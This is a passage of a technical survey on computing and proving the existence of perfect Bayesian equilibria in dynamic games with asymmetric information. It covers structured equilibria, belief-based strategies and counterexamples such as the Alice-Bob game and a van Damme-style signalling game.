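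Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, adapted this method to players with different objectives. In their model each player $i$ has a private type $x_t^i$, and everyone sees all actions. The players' initial types are independent. Player $i$'s type then moves from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $Q^i(x'\mid x,a_t)$, where $a_t$ lists everyone's actions. All the sets are finite. Players do not observe their payoffs until the game ends, because a payoff that depended on another player's type could reveal that type.

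In this model the public belief $\pi_t$ is a product of separate beliefs $\pi_t^i$, one about each player's type. After the actions $a_t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_{t+1}^i(x')=\frac{\sum_x \pi_t^i(x)\,\gamma_t^i(a_t^i\mid x)\,Q^i(x'\mid x,a_t)}{\sum_x \pi_t^i(x)\,\gamma_t^i(a_t^i\mid x)} .$$

Suppose a player's type is high or low with probability 1/2 each and never changes, and the prescription is the one above. If the player acts, the public belief in the high type becomes

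$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}=\frac23,$$

and if the player does not act, it becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.6}=\frac14 .$$

If types can change, players must also adjust their beliefs for that change. Suppose a high type turns low with probability 0.1 and a low type stays low. If the probability of a high type is $2/3$ after an action, the probability that next period's type is high is $0.9\times 2/3=0.6$.

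The formula uses the prescription the other players expect, which may differ from the one the player is using. If a low type secretly decides to act for certain, the others still raise their belief in the high type to 2/3 when they see the action. Had it followed the prescription, their belief would have averaged $0.4\times2/3+0.6\times1/4$, or about 0.42. A low type that wants to look high therefore has a reason to act apart from any immediate gain. But if the others expected low types always to act, the same action would lower their belief in the high type to 4/9.

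When an action has probability zero under the expected prescription, Vasal and colleagues assume that players learn nothing from it and adjust the old belief only for possible changes of type. This assumption affects which equilibria the method finds.

### The backward-forward algorithm

The algorithm first works backwards and finds a prescription for each player at every public belief, whether or not play will ever reach that belief. Let $F(\pi,\gamma,a)$ be the public belief that follows $\pi$ when players expect the prescriptions $\gamma$ and see the actions $a$. Let $V_t^i(\pi,x^i)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff from period $t$ onwards, with $V_{T+1}^i=0$. At each $\pi$, the algorithm looks for a profile of prescriptions $\tilde\gamma$ such that, for every player $i$ and type $x^i$,

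$$\tilde\gamma^i(\cdot\mid x^i)\in\arg\max_{\gamma^i(\cdot\mid x^i)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[r_t^i(x_t,a_t)+V_{t+1}^i\big(F(\pi,\tilde\gamma,a_t),\,x_{t+1}^i\big)\,\Big|\,x^i\Big].$$

In this expectation, the other players' types come from $\pi$ and their actions from $\tilde\gamma$, while player $i$'s own action comes from $\gamma^i$, the choice being evaluated. The maximum value becomes $V_t^i(\pi,x^i)$, and the calculation then moves back one period.

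The profile $\tilde\gamma$ appears on both sides of the equation because $F$ uses the expected prescription even for the player who is considering a change. Vasal and colleagues stress that the equation is not an ordinary best-response condition. Putting the new choice $\gamma^i$ into $F$ as well would be a mistake, because the other players would then be reacting to a change of plan they cannot see. For the low type who considers always acting, this mistake would give a public belief of 4/9 after the action instead of the correct 2/3.

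The backward pass produces a rule $\phi_t$ that assigns prescriptions to public beliefs. The forward pass starts from the prior distribution of types and turns this rule into strategies and beliefs for the original game. At each public record $c_t$ of past actions, with belief $\pi_t$, player $i$ takes action $a$ with probability $\phi_t^i[\pi_t](a\mid x_t^i)$. The function $F$ then gives the next belief for every combination of actions, including unexpected ones.

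Vasal and colleagues call the result a structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players' strategies depend on the past only through the public belief and their own current type. With two players and two types each, the public belief consists of two numbers in every period, however long the game has lasted. But these numbers vary continuously, so a computer often has to solve the equation on a grid of beliefs.

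### Two periods of paying for a public good

In one of their examples, two players decide in each of two periods whether to contribute to a public good. The good is worth 1 to each player if at least one contributes. Contributing costs 0.2 for a low-cost player and 1.2 for a high-cost player. Each player has a high cost with probability 0.1 and knows only their own cost.

A high-cost player never contributes in the second period. A low-cost player earns 0.8 by contributing, or can hold back and earn 1 if the other contributes. Let $\pi^i$ be the public belief that player $i$ has a high cost. The stage equation has several solutions at some beliefs, and Vasal and colleagues choose the following:

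| Public beliefs in period 2 | What low-cost players do |
|---|---|
| both below 0.2 | player $i$ contributes with probability $0.8/(1-\pi^i)$ |
| one below 0.2, the other above | only the player with the lower $\pi^i$ contributes |
| both above 0.2 | both contribute |

With these values for the second period, the first-period equation has a solution in which player 1 never contributes and player 2 contributes exactly when its cost is low. A low-cost player 1 expects 0.9 in the first period from player 2's contributions and 0.8 in the second, a total of 1.7. By contributing, it would get 0.8 in each period, or 1.6. A low-cost player 2 also earns 1.6 by contributing. If it didn't contribute, player 1 would conclude that player 2's cost was high, and would contribute in the second period if player 1's own cost was low. But player 2 would then get nothing in the first period and only 0.9 in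 the second.

This equilibrium depends on how players interpret a first-period contribution from player 1, which never happens when both follow their strategies. Under the chosen rule, the belief that player 1 has a high cost stays at 0.1. If a contribution instead convinced player 2 that player 1's cost was high, a low-cost player 2 would contribute for certain in the second period. A low-cost player 1 could then expect $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.8=0.98$ in that period. Contributing in the first period would earn it a total of 1.78, so it would deviate.

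The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each low-cost player contributes in the first period with probability 20/27, or about 0.74. Holding back raises the public belief that a player's cost is high from 0.1 to 0.3. If the other player has contributed, and so revealed a low cost, that player will have to contribute again in the second period. This later advantage exactly offsets the lower first-period payoff from holding back.

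With an infinite horizon and discounting, a single equation that determines the values and prescriptions together replaces the backward pass. Vasal and colleagues solved it numerically for this game with a discount factor of 0.95. In their simulations, the players learned each other's costs within a few rounds from almost any starting belief. A low-cost player's normalised payoff was between 0.865 and 0.894 per period. Two low-cost players would average 0.9 if they coordinated perfectly, so that exactly one contributed each time, and at most 0.81 if they randomised independently. Some high-cost players also contributed, even though the immediate payoff was 0.2 worse than getting nothing, because contributing helped to coordinate later contributions.

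### Why a longer memory does not help a deviator

The algorithm searches only among strategies that depend on the public belief and the current type, but a player in the original game can use its whole private history. In an equilibrium, therefore, no player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that uses parts of that history the algorithm leaves out.

It does so because player $i$ cannot learn anything further about the others from its private history. The public belief about the others' types uses their actual prescriptions and actions, so it stays correct from player $i$'s point of view even after $i$ deviates. Player $i$'s own past types add no information about the others because, given the actions, the players' types evolve independently. The public belief about player $i$ may be wrong after $i$ deviates, but $i$ knows how the others will calculate it.

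Player $i$ therefore faces a problem like the single controller's. The pair $(\pi_t,x_t^i)$ serves as the state. The distribution of the next pair depends only on the current pair and on $i$'s action, so player $i$ gains nothing by remembering how play reached the current pair.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, set out the proof as a backward induction. Let $W_t^i(h_t^i;\tau_i)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff from private history $h_t^i$ onwards under an arbitrary strategy $\tau_i$, with the others following the equilibrium. Suppose $V_{t+1}^i\ge W_{t+1}^i$ at every private history in period $t+1$. Then, leaving out discounting,

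$$\begin{aligned}V_t^i(\pi_t,x_t^i)&\ge\mathbb{E}^{\tau_i}\big[r_t^i+V_{t+1}^i(\pi_{t+1},x_{t+1}^i)\mid h_t^i\big]\\&\ge\mathbb{E}^{\tau_i}\big[r_t^i+W_{t+1}^i(h_{t+1}^i;\tau_i)\mid h_t^i\big]=W_t^i(h_t^i;\tau_i).\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because the stage equation allows every choice of action probabilities for type $x_t^i$. The second is the induction assumption. The equilibrium strategy attains $V_t^i$, so no strategy of any kind does better. This holds both on and off path because the backward pass covers every public belief. The beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, are independent across players, and are the same for all observers, as Fudenberg and Tirole's definition requires. The strategies and beliefs therefore form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the original game if every stage equation has a solution.

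Vasal and colleagues also prove, conversely, that the algorithm can generate every structured equilibrium. But a game may have other equilibria in which players respond to past events that no longer affect payoffs. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, has no private types, so the public belief never changes, and the method misses the equilibria in which players sustain cooperation by punishing defection.

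For any strategy profile, including these equilibria, some structured profile gives the same expected payoffs, but converting to that profile doesn't preserve equilibrium. Each player's structured strategy depends on everyone's original strategies, so if one player deviates from the original profile, several players' strategies may change in the converted one.

### Common-information equilibria

*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) develops a closely related concept for a somewhat broader model. Besides private states, the model has a public state and noisy public observations of each player's private state. The way players update beliefs is part of the equilibrium. It must agree with Bayes' rule where the rule applies, and after a surprise it can be anything that assigns probability zero to impossible states. Vasal and colleagues instead choose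 one rule for surprises in advance.

To identify the impossible states, Ouyang and colleagues use a second, "signalling-free" belief. They compute it from the public observations and the laws of motion, treating past actions as if players had fixed them in advance and inferring nothing from the choice of actions. A state with probability zero under this belief could not have occurred, whatever strategies the players used.

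The stage problem becomes an ordinary Bayesian game once the update rule and the later values are given. The algorithm has to find a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of this game whose strategies produce that same update rule. Ouyang and colleagues say each step is about as hard as finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a two-period game.

In their example, two devices share a radio channel for two periods. Each can store one data packet, and a new packet arrives with probability 1/2 in each period. If exactly one device transmits, both earn 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and stay where they are. A device that is already holding a packet when a new one arrives loses 2.

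In the last period, a device with a packet should transmit if the other will transmit with probability below 2/3. In the equilibrium that Ouyang and colleagues choose, the public belief about who has a packet determines who transmits. If the first device has a packet with probability 0.6 and the second with probability just under 2/3, each transmits whenever it can. The second device, if it has a packet, expects a payoff of $1-2\times0.6=-0.2$. Once the belief about the second device reaches 2/3, the first stays silent, and the second can expect a payoff of 1. So a small change in belief can cause a large change in payoff.

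The meaning of a device's silence in the first period depends on what the other device expected it to do. Suppose the device initially has a packet with probability 1/2. If the other device expected it to transmit any packet it had, silence shows that it had none, and the belief that it has a packet in the next period is 1/2, the chance of a new arrival. If the other device expected it to stay silent whether or not it had a packet, silence is uninformative, and the belief is $1/2+1/2\times1/2=3/4$. The same silence can therefore put the belief below or above the threshold.

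### When beliefs do not depend on strategies

The problem is much easier when players cannot learn anything useful from one another's choices. This happens, for example, when all private information becomes public one period later. The public belief about that information then becomes certain, so the update doesn't depend on which prescriptions the players used. One can calculate the beliefs first and then work backwards, solving an ordinary Bayesian game in each period. Nayyar and others used this approach to compute common-information-based Markov perfect equilibria.

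Ouyang and colleagues explain that signalling can occur even when a player's private information affects only that player's own payoffs, since the others can use the information to predict what the player will do. Signalling does not occur when the information is irrelevant to everyone's later payoffs.

Tavafoghi and colleagues later extended the common-information method to games in which players may see neither the state nor one another's actions. A player's private information is then a growing list of observations instead of a single current type. In the 2018 version, each player compresses this list into "sufficient private information", a summary that the player can update as new information arrives and use in place of the full list to predict payoffs, later observations and the other players' summaries. The public belief is a joint distribution over the state and all the players' summaries.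 If players share their observations with a two-period delay, for instance, each player's summary may need to contain only the observations that player has not yet shared. The method saves little work when no short summary exists.

### Private measurements with Gaussian noise

Two pursuers of the same target, or a pursuer and an evader, may share almost no information during play. In the standard linear-quadratic-Gaussian model of such a contest, the state and the players' measurements follow

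$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+B^1u_t^1+B^2u_t^2+w_t,\qquad y_t^i=C^ix_t+v_t^i,$$

where $u_t^i$ is player $i$'s control and $w_t$ and $v_t^i$ are Gaussian noise. Player 1 tries to minimise a quadratic cost that player 2 tries to maximise. Each sees only its own measurements and controls.

A single controller can solve this model in two separate parts. It estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which updates the estimate after each measurement, and applies a linear control rule to the estimate. The best filter doesn't depend on the control rule because the controller knows its own inputs and can account for them. In the game, player 1 doesn't know player 2's input, so it must estimate what player 2 believes. Player 2's beliefs depend partly on what player 2 believes about player 1's estimate, and so on without end.

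The players share only the model and the initial distribution, so the public belief about the state does not depend on any measurement. One could define prescriptions on entire measurement records, but the records would grow every period. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026) write in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* that they know of no method for dividing such games into one-period problems.

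They instead let the players take turns to improve their strategies. At first player 2 does nothing, so player 1 solves a single-controller problem and needs an estimate with as many components as the state, say $n$. Player 2 then treats player 1's rule as fixed and estimates both the state and player 1's estimate, which takes $2n$ components. Player 1's next response takes $3n$, and each further response adds another $n$. In their spacecraft pursuit, where the state has six components, the fourth strategy needs 24. But in their experiments the value of the game settled after a few rounds, because higher-order beliefs were hard for either player to observe or influence and so made little difference. If the strategies themselves converge, they form a Nash equilibrium among linear strategies of this type.

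In the companion paper *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026), the same three researchers limit the growth by having each player assume that the opponent's estimate equals its own, which keeps each estimate at $n$ components. A forward pass computes the filters for given control rules, and a backward pass computes the control rules for given filters. Each pass needs the other's output, so the algorithm repeats both until the results stop changing. Vasal and colleagues' algorithm instead makes one backward pass over all beliefs and then one forward pass.

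The researchers tested the shortcut on a pursuit in the plane, in which both players measure their relative position. They compared the cost to the pursuer with the cost when the players may form beliefs of any order:

| Sensors | Beliefs of any order | Limited beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally noisy | 0.002895 | 0.002872 | 1% |
| pursuer's accurate, evader's almost useless | 0.001092 | 0.001193 | 9% |
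| pursuer's almost useless, evader's accurate | 4.0241 | 3.8623 | 4% |

The paper gives the second difference as 8 per cent, but the listed costs imply 9. The penalty on the evader's effort also varies between cases, so only costs in the same row are comparable. It makes sense that the shortcut works best with similar sensors, since a player with an accurate sensor would be wrong to assume that a nearly blind opponent shares its estimate. The strategies can differ considerably even when the costs are close.

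Guan and colleagues call the result an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They demonstrate convergence only in experiments and prove no bound on what a player could gain by deviating. Their equilibrium condition also covers only linear strategies based on the limited estimates, although nonlinear strategies can do better in games of this kind. Their guarantee is therefore much weaker than the one for structured equilibria, which hold against every strategy a player could use.

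In the experiments, a poor sensor also raised the pursuer's average cost. The cost was 0.0029 with equally good sensors and 0.0076 when the variance of the pursuer's measurement noise in one direction was 50 times as large. Making the pursuer's controls 50 per cent more effective in that direction reduced the cost only to 0.0055, still almost twice the original figure.

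## When equilibria in belief-based strategies exist

The backward method of the last section produces a perfect Bayesian equilibrium whenever every stage equation has a solution. These equations do not always have solutions, even though every finite game has a sequential equilibrium. In some finite games, the players can reach an equilibrium only by using details of the past that the public belief leaves out.

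### A game with no belief-based equilibrium

Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, give a zero-sum example with two players, Alice and Bob. A state is high or low with equal probability, and only Alice sees it. She can keep the state as it is, for which Bob pays her a bonus of 1/6, or flip it, which earns her nothing. Bob sees whether she kept or flipped it, but never sees the state itself. He then chooses up or down. He pays Alice 2 if he chooses up and the state is now high, 1 if he chooses down and the state is now low, and otherwise nothing. (The argument works for any bonus between 0 and 1/3.)

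Let $q$ be the public belief that the state is now high. Bob loses $2q$ on average if he chooses up and $1-q$ if he chooses down, so he chooses up if $q<1/3$ and down if $q>1/3$. As $q$ rises past 1/3, Alice's expected payoff from Bob's choice therefore drops from 2 to 0 if the state is high, and jumps from 0 to 1 if it is low. At exactly 1/3, Bob is indifferent and may choose up with any probability.

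In the game's only Nash equilibrium, Alice makes the final state high with probability 1/3, whichever state she starts from. The public belief is then 1/3 whether she keeps or flips. Bob chooses up with probability 1/2 after a flip and 1/6 after a keep, which makes Alice indifferent in both states:

| Initial state | Alice keeps | Alice flips |
|---|---|---|
| low | $1/6+5/6=1$ | $2\times1/2=1$ |
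| high | $1/6+2\times1/6=1/2$ | $1\times1/2=1/2$ |

Bob cannot do this with a belief-based strategy. His belief is the same after both moves, so he would have to choose up with the same probability $\varphi$ after each. Alice would then be indifferent in the low state only if $2\varphi=1/6+1-\varphi$, which gives $\varphi=7/18$, and in the high state only if $1/6+2\varphi=1-\varphi$, which gives $\varphi=5/18$.

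Tang and colleagues show that there is no other equilibrium by using the fact that, in a zero-sum game, Alice's equilibrium strategy must maximise the payoff she can guarantee herself. This guaranteed payoff is piecewise linear in her two probabilities, so it is enough to compare the corners of the pieces. The strategy above guarantees 3/4, and the next best corner, always keeping, guarantees 2/3. Since Alice randomises in both states, Bob must make her indifferent in both, which determines his two probabilities. Play reaches both of Bob's private histories with positive probability, so a different rule for beliefs after zero-probability events would not change this result.

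The game does have approximate equilibria in belief-based strategies. Suppose Alice makes the final state high with probability $1/3+\delta$ from the low state and 1/3 from the high state, where $\delta$ is small. The public beliefs after a flip and a keep are then

$$\frac{1/3+\delta}{1+\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1/3}{1-\delta}.$$

The two beliefs differ slightly, so Bob can use a probability of 1/2 at the first and 1/6 at the second. Alice is still indifferent, and Bob could gain less than $\delta$ by deviating after either move. But as $\delta$ goes to zero, the two beliefs converge while Bob's probabilities remain 1/2 and 1/6. The limit is the Nash equilibrium, which is not belief-based.

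### Why the fixed-point argument fails

Kakutani's theorem requires best responses to have a closed graph. Vasal and colleagues show that this can fail in a stage equation because continuation values can jump, as Alice's do, or because the belief update can jump when an action's probability reaches zero. If only high types act, and they do so with probability $\varepsilon$, the belief in a high type after an action is 1 for every $\varepsilon>0$. At $\varepsilon=0$, Vasal and colleagues' rule for surprises leaves the belief unchanged.

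They prove existence under a condition that makes such jumps harmless. Their theorem covers one stage of a game with two players, two actions each, two possible types each that never change, and immediate payoffs that do not depend on the other player's type. A prescription profile then consists of four probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_4$, one for each type of each player. Let $f_j(p)$ be the advantage of action 1 over action 0 for the type with probability $p_j$. The stage equation becomes

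$$p_j\in\arg\max_{a\in[0,1]} a\,f_j(p)\qquad\text{for } j=1,\dots,4 .$$

The condition is that wherever some $f_j$ jumps, either $f_j$ is zero at that point or it has the same sign there as at all nearby points. In the first case, every probability is optimal at the jump, so any limit of best responses is a best response. In the second, the best response does not change near the jump. In the counterexample, Alice's type can change from one period to the next and Bob's payoff depends on it, so this theorem does not apply.

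The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The first-period equation in the public-good game of the last section violates it, but Vasal and colleagues still found solutions. They suggest searching such equations case by case. Each of the four probabilities is 0, 1 or strictly in between, which gives $3^4=81$ cases. In 16 of these no type randomises, so one only has to check four signs. In another 32, one type randomises and a single equation remains. Only one case requires solving for all four probabilities at once.

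### Games in which players can ignore their private information

Ouyang and colleagues prove that equilibria in belief-based strategies exist for a class of games in which no player has a reason to signal. Each player has finitely many actions. At certain dates the state changes and generates public observations, and the players' actions affect neither. Between these dates the players may move in a known order, each seeing the earlier moves. A player's private information can affect the other players' payoffs but not that player's own. For example, an adviser might know something that affects only the client's payoff.

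The proof constructs an equilibrium in which the players' actions do not depend on their private information. Actions then reveal nothing, so the public belief depends only on the laws of motion and the public observations. No player can gain by using private information, because that information does not affect the player's own payoffs, the player cannot influence the state, and the others will not react to what an action might reveal. Each stage reduces to an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium. The theorem therefore guarantees only an equilibrium without communication, even in games where the players would benefit from sharing what they know.

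Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that belief-based equilibria exist throughout their general model, in which actions may affect private states and payoffs may depend on the player's own state. They noted that a game has such an equilibrium if one of its perfect Bayesian equilibria specifies the same behaviour after any two public records that lead to the same public belief. Alice and Bob's game belongs to this model, but its only equilibrium specifies different behaviour after two records that lead to the same belief, so the conjecture is false. According to Tang and colleagues, an example in a 2023 paper on games among teams had already refuted it.

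A belief-based equilibrium can exist despite the jump. Continuation values also jump in the radio-channel game of the last section, and Ouyang and colleagues still computed such an equilibrium there. Existence also depends on how the game is described. Their strategies may depend on a public state as well as on beliefs, so recording Alice's last move as a public state would restore the equilibrium, but the strategies would then use part of the history that the belief was meant to replace.

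### A general theorem and the counterexample

*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) states a theorem that, in the model with independent types and public actions, a structured equilibrium always exists over a finite horizon, even when types and actions come from compact metric spaces. Tang and colleagues do not discuss this theorem, but their game satisfies its assumptions. Bob has a single type, Alice's type is the state, and one can give each player an idle move in the period when the other acts. The theorem therefore cannot be correct as stated.

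The proof follows the one for finite games, but considers only strategies that specify the same behaviour whenever the public beliefs are the same. The fixed-point theorem requires this set of strategies to be compact. However, the set is not closed, because it contains each of the approximate equilibria described above but not their limit.

Vasal also cites a 2017 thesis by Hamidreza Tavafoghi as proving existence for zero-sum games. Alice and Bob's game is zero-sum, so any such theorem must need further assumptions.

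### Information that players can safely discard

Tang and colleagues obtain general existence results for finite games by compressing private histories in a way that, unlike a public belief, does not depend on strategies. Let $k_t^i$ be a summary of player $i$'s private history that the player can update from the previous summary and the newest information. It might contain the last observation or the number of times the player has taken some action.

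The summaries are mutually sufficient if each player can rely on their own summary whenever the others rely on theirs. Formally, if the others use any strategies $\sigma_{-i}$ based on their summaries, then for every strategy of player $i$,

$$P^\sigma(k_{t+1}^i\mid h_t^i,a_t^i)=P^{\sigma_{-i}}(k_{t+1}^i\mid k_t^i,a_t^i),\qquad \mathbb{E}^\sigma[r_t^i\mid h_t^i,a_t^i]=r^{\sigma_{-i}}(k_t^i,a_t^i).$$

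The full private history $h_t^i$ on the left therefore predicts the next summary and the current payoff no better than $k_t^i$ does. Tang and colleagues prove that a finite game with mutually sufficient summaries has a sequential equilibrium in which every player uses only the summary. A strategy is then a finite list of probabilities that the modeller can fix in advance, and a fixed-point argument works. No player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that uses the full private history.

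When all players observe the state and past actions, the current state alone is a mutually sufficient summary. When public beliefs do not depend on strategies, the public belief and each player's private information together also form such a summary. The method based on public beliefs therefore always finds an equilibrium in finite games where nobody can signal.

Mutually sufficient summaries may still eliminate some equilibria. Suppose Alice chooses 0 or 1, and Bob pays her that amount. Bob sees her choice and then adds 1 to her payoff or subtracts 1 from it, without affecting his own. Since the past does not affect his remaining payoff, a summary that records nothing is sufficient for him. But if he adds 1 after she chooses 0 and subtracts 1 after she chooses 1, she chooses 0 and he loses nothing, whereas if he ignores her choice, she chooses 1 and he loses 1.

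A stronger condition preserves every equilibrium payoff. Player $i$'s summary is unilaterally sufficient if, for all strategies of all players,

$$P^\sigma(x_t,h_t^1,\dots,h_t^N\mid k_t^i)=F^{\sigma_i}(h_t^i\mid k_t^i)\;\Phi^{\sigma_{-i}}(x_t,h_t^{-i}\mid k_t^i),$$

where $h_t^{-i}$ is the list of the other players' private histories. Given the summary, the discarded part of player $i$'s history says nothing about the state, the others' histories or the strategies they are using. The player can therefore treat it as a private lottery. Any strategy that uses it can be replaced by one that takes each action with the same overall probability given the summary:

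$$\rho_i(a\mid k_t^i)=\sum_{h_t^i}\sigma_i(a\mid h_t^i)\,F^{\sigma_i}(h_t^i\mid k_t^i).$$

If every player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, strategies based on those summaries give the same sets of Nash and sequential equilibrium payoffs as unrestricted strategies.

In the model with independent types and public actions, a player's current type and the full public record form such a summary. Players can therefore forget their own earlier types, but they cannot, in general, replace the public record with a belief. In the last section's example, with two types and two actions per player, dropping the earlier types reduces the number of private histories in period 10 from about 268 million to $2\times4^9=524{,}288$. The number still grows exponentially with time.

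The result about payoffs does not extend to weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In an example by Tang and colleagues, both players have independent types of −1 or 1. Bob can first raise his own payoff by 0.2, which lowers Alice's by 1. Alice and Bob then simultaneously choose −1, 0 or 1. Choosing 0 is always optimal for Alice, and choosing −1 or 1 is equally good only if it matches Bob's type. Bob loses 1 if their choices coincide.

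Alice can deter Bob from taking the 0.2 by playing each of the three numbers with probability 1/3, so that he loses 1/3 on average. But no single belief makes both −1 and 1 as good for her as 0. The weak version lets her believe, after Bob takes the money, that his type equals her own. She can then choose her own type with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so that from Bob's point of view each number has probability 1/3. If she has to ignore her type, the threat fails. Her beliefs also satisfy Watson's plain consistency, but sequential equilibrium excludes them because her type contains no information about his.

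Tang and colleagues leave open whether some other summary that does depend on strategies could guarantee existence.

### Stationary strategies when everyone sees the state

A similar difficulty arises in stochastic games, where all players see the current state and their actions affect the next one. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. With finitely many states and actions and discounted payoffs, an equilibrium in stationary strategies exists. With a continuum of states, such an equilibrium may not exist, even though there is no private information.

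The problem is again having to choose one continuation for each state. Each strategy in a sequence can switch between two equilibria more rapidly than the last as the state varies. Average payoffs then converge, but the limiting strategy mixes the two equilibria at each state, which need not be an equilibrium. Strategies that depend on history can avoid this by choosing different continuations at the same state. Jean-François Mertens and T. Parthasarathy used such strategies to prove that subgame-perfect equilibria exist when transition probabilities vary continuously in a strong sense.

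In 2013 Yehuda Levy published two examples intended to show that stationary equilibria can fail to exist. The first has deterministic transitions and lacks even approximate stationary equilibria. In the second, all transition probabilities have densities with respect to one fixed distribution. Andrew McLennan found an error in the second example, and their joint correction in 2015 includes a new example by Levy that works, which shows that such densities do not guarantee an exact stationary equilibrium.

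He and Sun showed in 2017 that a stationary equilibrium exists if the transitions also have enough residual randomness. In a simple case of their condition, the next state has two parts, $y$ and $z$. The current state and actions affect the distribution of $y$, but given $y$, the distribution of $z$ is continuous and does not depend on the current state or actions. The players can use $z$ as a public lottery to choose among continuation equilibria. This makes the set of expected continuation payoffs convex, as the fixed-point argument requires.

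Approximate equilibria need less. Suppose the states form a compact set, there are finitely many actions, and payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, the latter in the sense that nearby states assign nearly the same probability to every event. One can divide the states into finitely many small cells and treat all states in a cell as identical. The resulting finite game has a stationary equilibrium. If the simplification changes each period's payoff and the probability of any event by at most $\delta$, and payoffs in each period lie between 0 and 1, then it changes the total discounted payoff of any strategy profile by at most

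$$\frac{\delta}{(1-\beta)^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor. No player in the original game can gain more than twice this amount by deviating from the finite game's equilibrium. With $\beta=0.9$, the bound is $200\delta$, so a good approximation may need very small cells.

### A stopping game with foresight

When no general theorem applies, one can try to guess the form of an equilibrium and then prove the guess right. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* does this for a game in continuous time. Two players watch a Brownian motion $X$ (a continuous random path) that starts between 0 and 1. The game ends when either player stops it or the path reaches 0 or 1. The minimiser then pays the maximiser an amount that depends on the path's position and on who stopped. These amounts typically rise with the position, and each player would rather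 the other stopped first. Only the minimiser knows from the start which endpoint the path will reach.

The paper bases its definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium on Markov perfect equilibrium for stopping games in which both players have the same information. Under the conjectured strategies, a minimiser who knows that the path will end at 0 never stops. One who knows that it will end at 1 sometimes stops, at random, but only when the path is at its highest point so far. The maximiser stops when the path falls below a threshold that depends on this running maximum.

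The guess determines the beliefs. For a Brownian motion at position $x$, the probability of reaching 1 before 0 is $x$. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that a minimiser who knows the path will end at 1 has not stopped by the time the maximum is $m$. If the game is still going, Bayes' rule gives the maximiser the belief

$$\frac{x\,p(m)}{x\,p(m)+1-x}$$

that the path will end at 1. With $x=0.6$ and $p(m)=0.5$, for example, the belief is $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43. So the maximiser learns both from the path and from the minimiser's failure to stop.

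This explains why the minimiser ever stops, despite the advantage of letting the other player stop. Continued play makes the maximiser more pessimistic and more willing to stop, because a minimiser who expects the path to end at 1 might have stopped already. If the maximiser's initial belief is too high for the equilibrium, this type of minimiser stops with positive probability at the start, so the belief drops if the game continues.

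The remaining task is to find the threshold and the rate of stopping, which depend on each other. The maximiser's threshold depends on the belief, the belief depends on the minimiser's rate of stopping, and the minimiser will randomise only if the threshold makes stopping and waiting equally good. The paper writes these conditions as a system of differential equations for the value of the game and the expected payments of the two types of minimiser, with unknown boundaries. The value is the average of the two types' expected payments, weighted by the maximiser's belief. Solving the system gives candidate strategies and beliefs, and a separate verification proves that they form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

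Earlier work had proved that equilibria exist in a broad class of zero-sum stopping games with asymmetric information, but did not show what they look like in a case like this one. The explicit solution also shows that foresight can be valuable. In one example with linear payoffs, the game is trivial when both players have the same information, but foresight strictly reduces the minimiser's expected loss.

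## Games with a continuum of actions or types that have no equilibrium

Alice and Bob's game in the last section has no equilibrium in belief-based strategies, but like every finite game it has an equilibrium in unrestricted strategies. A game with a continuum of actions or types may not have one, even if its payoffs are continuous and it lasts only one or two periods. Some of these games have Nash equilibria, but none that are rational off path. Others have no Nash equilibrium, and a few don't even have an approximate one.

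### A signalling game

Nature draws a type $t$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A sender sees $t$ and chooses a number $a$ between −1 and 1. A receiver sees $a$ but not $t$, and chooses $b=1$ or $b=-1$. Their payoffs are

$$u_S=-\lvert t-b+a\rvert,\qquad u_R=ab.$$

Greinecker and colleagues give this version of a game that goes back to Eric van Damme and Alejandro Manelli. The sender would like the receiver's choice to equal the type, and would also like to choose a number close to 0:

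| Sender's payoff | Receiver chooses 1 | Receiver chooses −1 |
|---|---|---|
| type 1 | $-\lvert a\rvert$ | $-(2+a)$ |
| type −1 | $-(2-a)$ | $-\lvert a\rvert$ |

The receiver's payoff does not depend on the type, so its beliefs do not matter. It must choose 1 after a positive number and −1 after a negative one. After 0 it is indifferent, so it may choose 1 with any probability $\beta$.

Consider a sender of type 1. Choosing a small positive number $a$ gives it a payoff of $-a$, which can be arbitrarily close to 0, so any optimal choice must give it exactly 0. No positive number does, and every negative number gives it −1 or less. The only remaining choice is $a=0$, which gives $-2(1-\beta)$, and this equals 0 only if $\beta=1$. By the same reasoning, type −1 has an optimal choice only if $\beta=0$. Since $\beta$ cannot be both 1 and 0, no assessment is sequentially rational, whatever the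 beliefs, and the game has no perfect Bayesian equilibrium, even in the weak version.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium. Van Damme found one in which the sender avoids numbers near 0 because the receiver would respond badly to them. For example, suppose the sender chooses $t/2$, and the receiver matches the sign of any number of size 1/2 or more and tosses a fair coin after any smaller number. The sender then earns −1/2. It would earn −1 or less on average with a number smaller in size, because the coin would give the wrong reply half the time, and it would also earn less with a larger number or the wrong sign. The coin toss is an empty threat, like the incumbent's threat to fight entry, because if the sender did choose 1/4, the receiver would do better to reply with 1.

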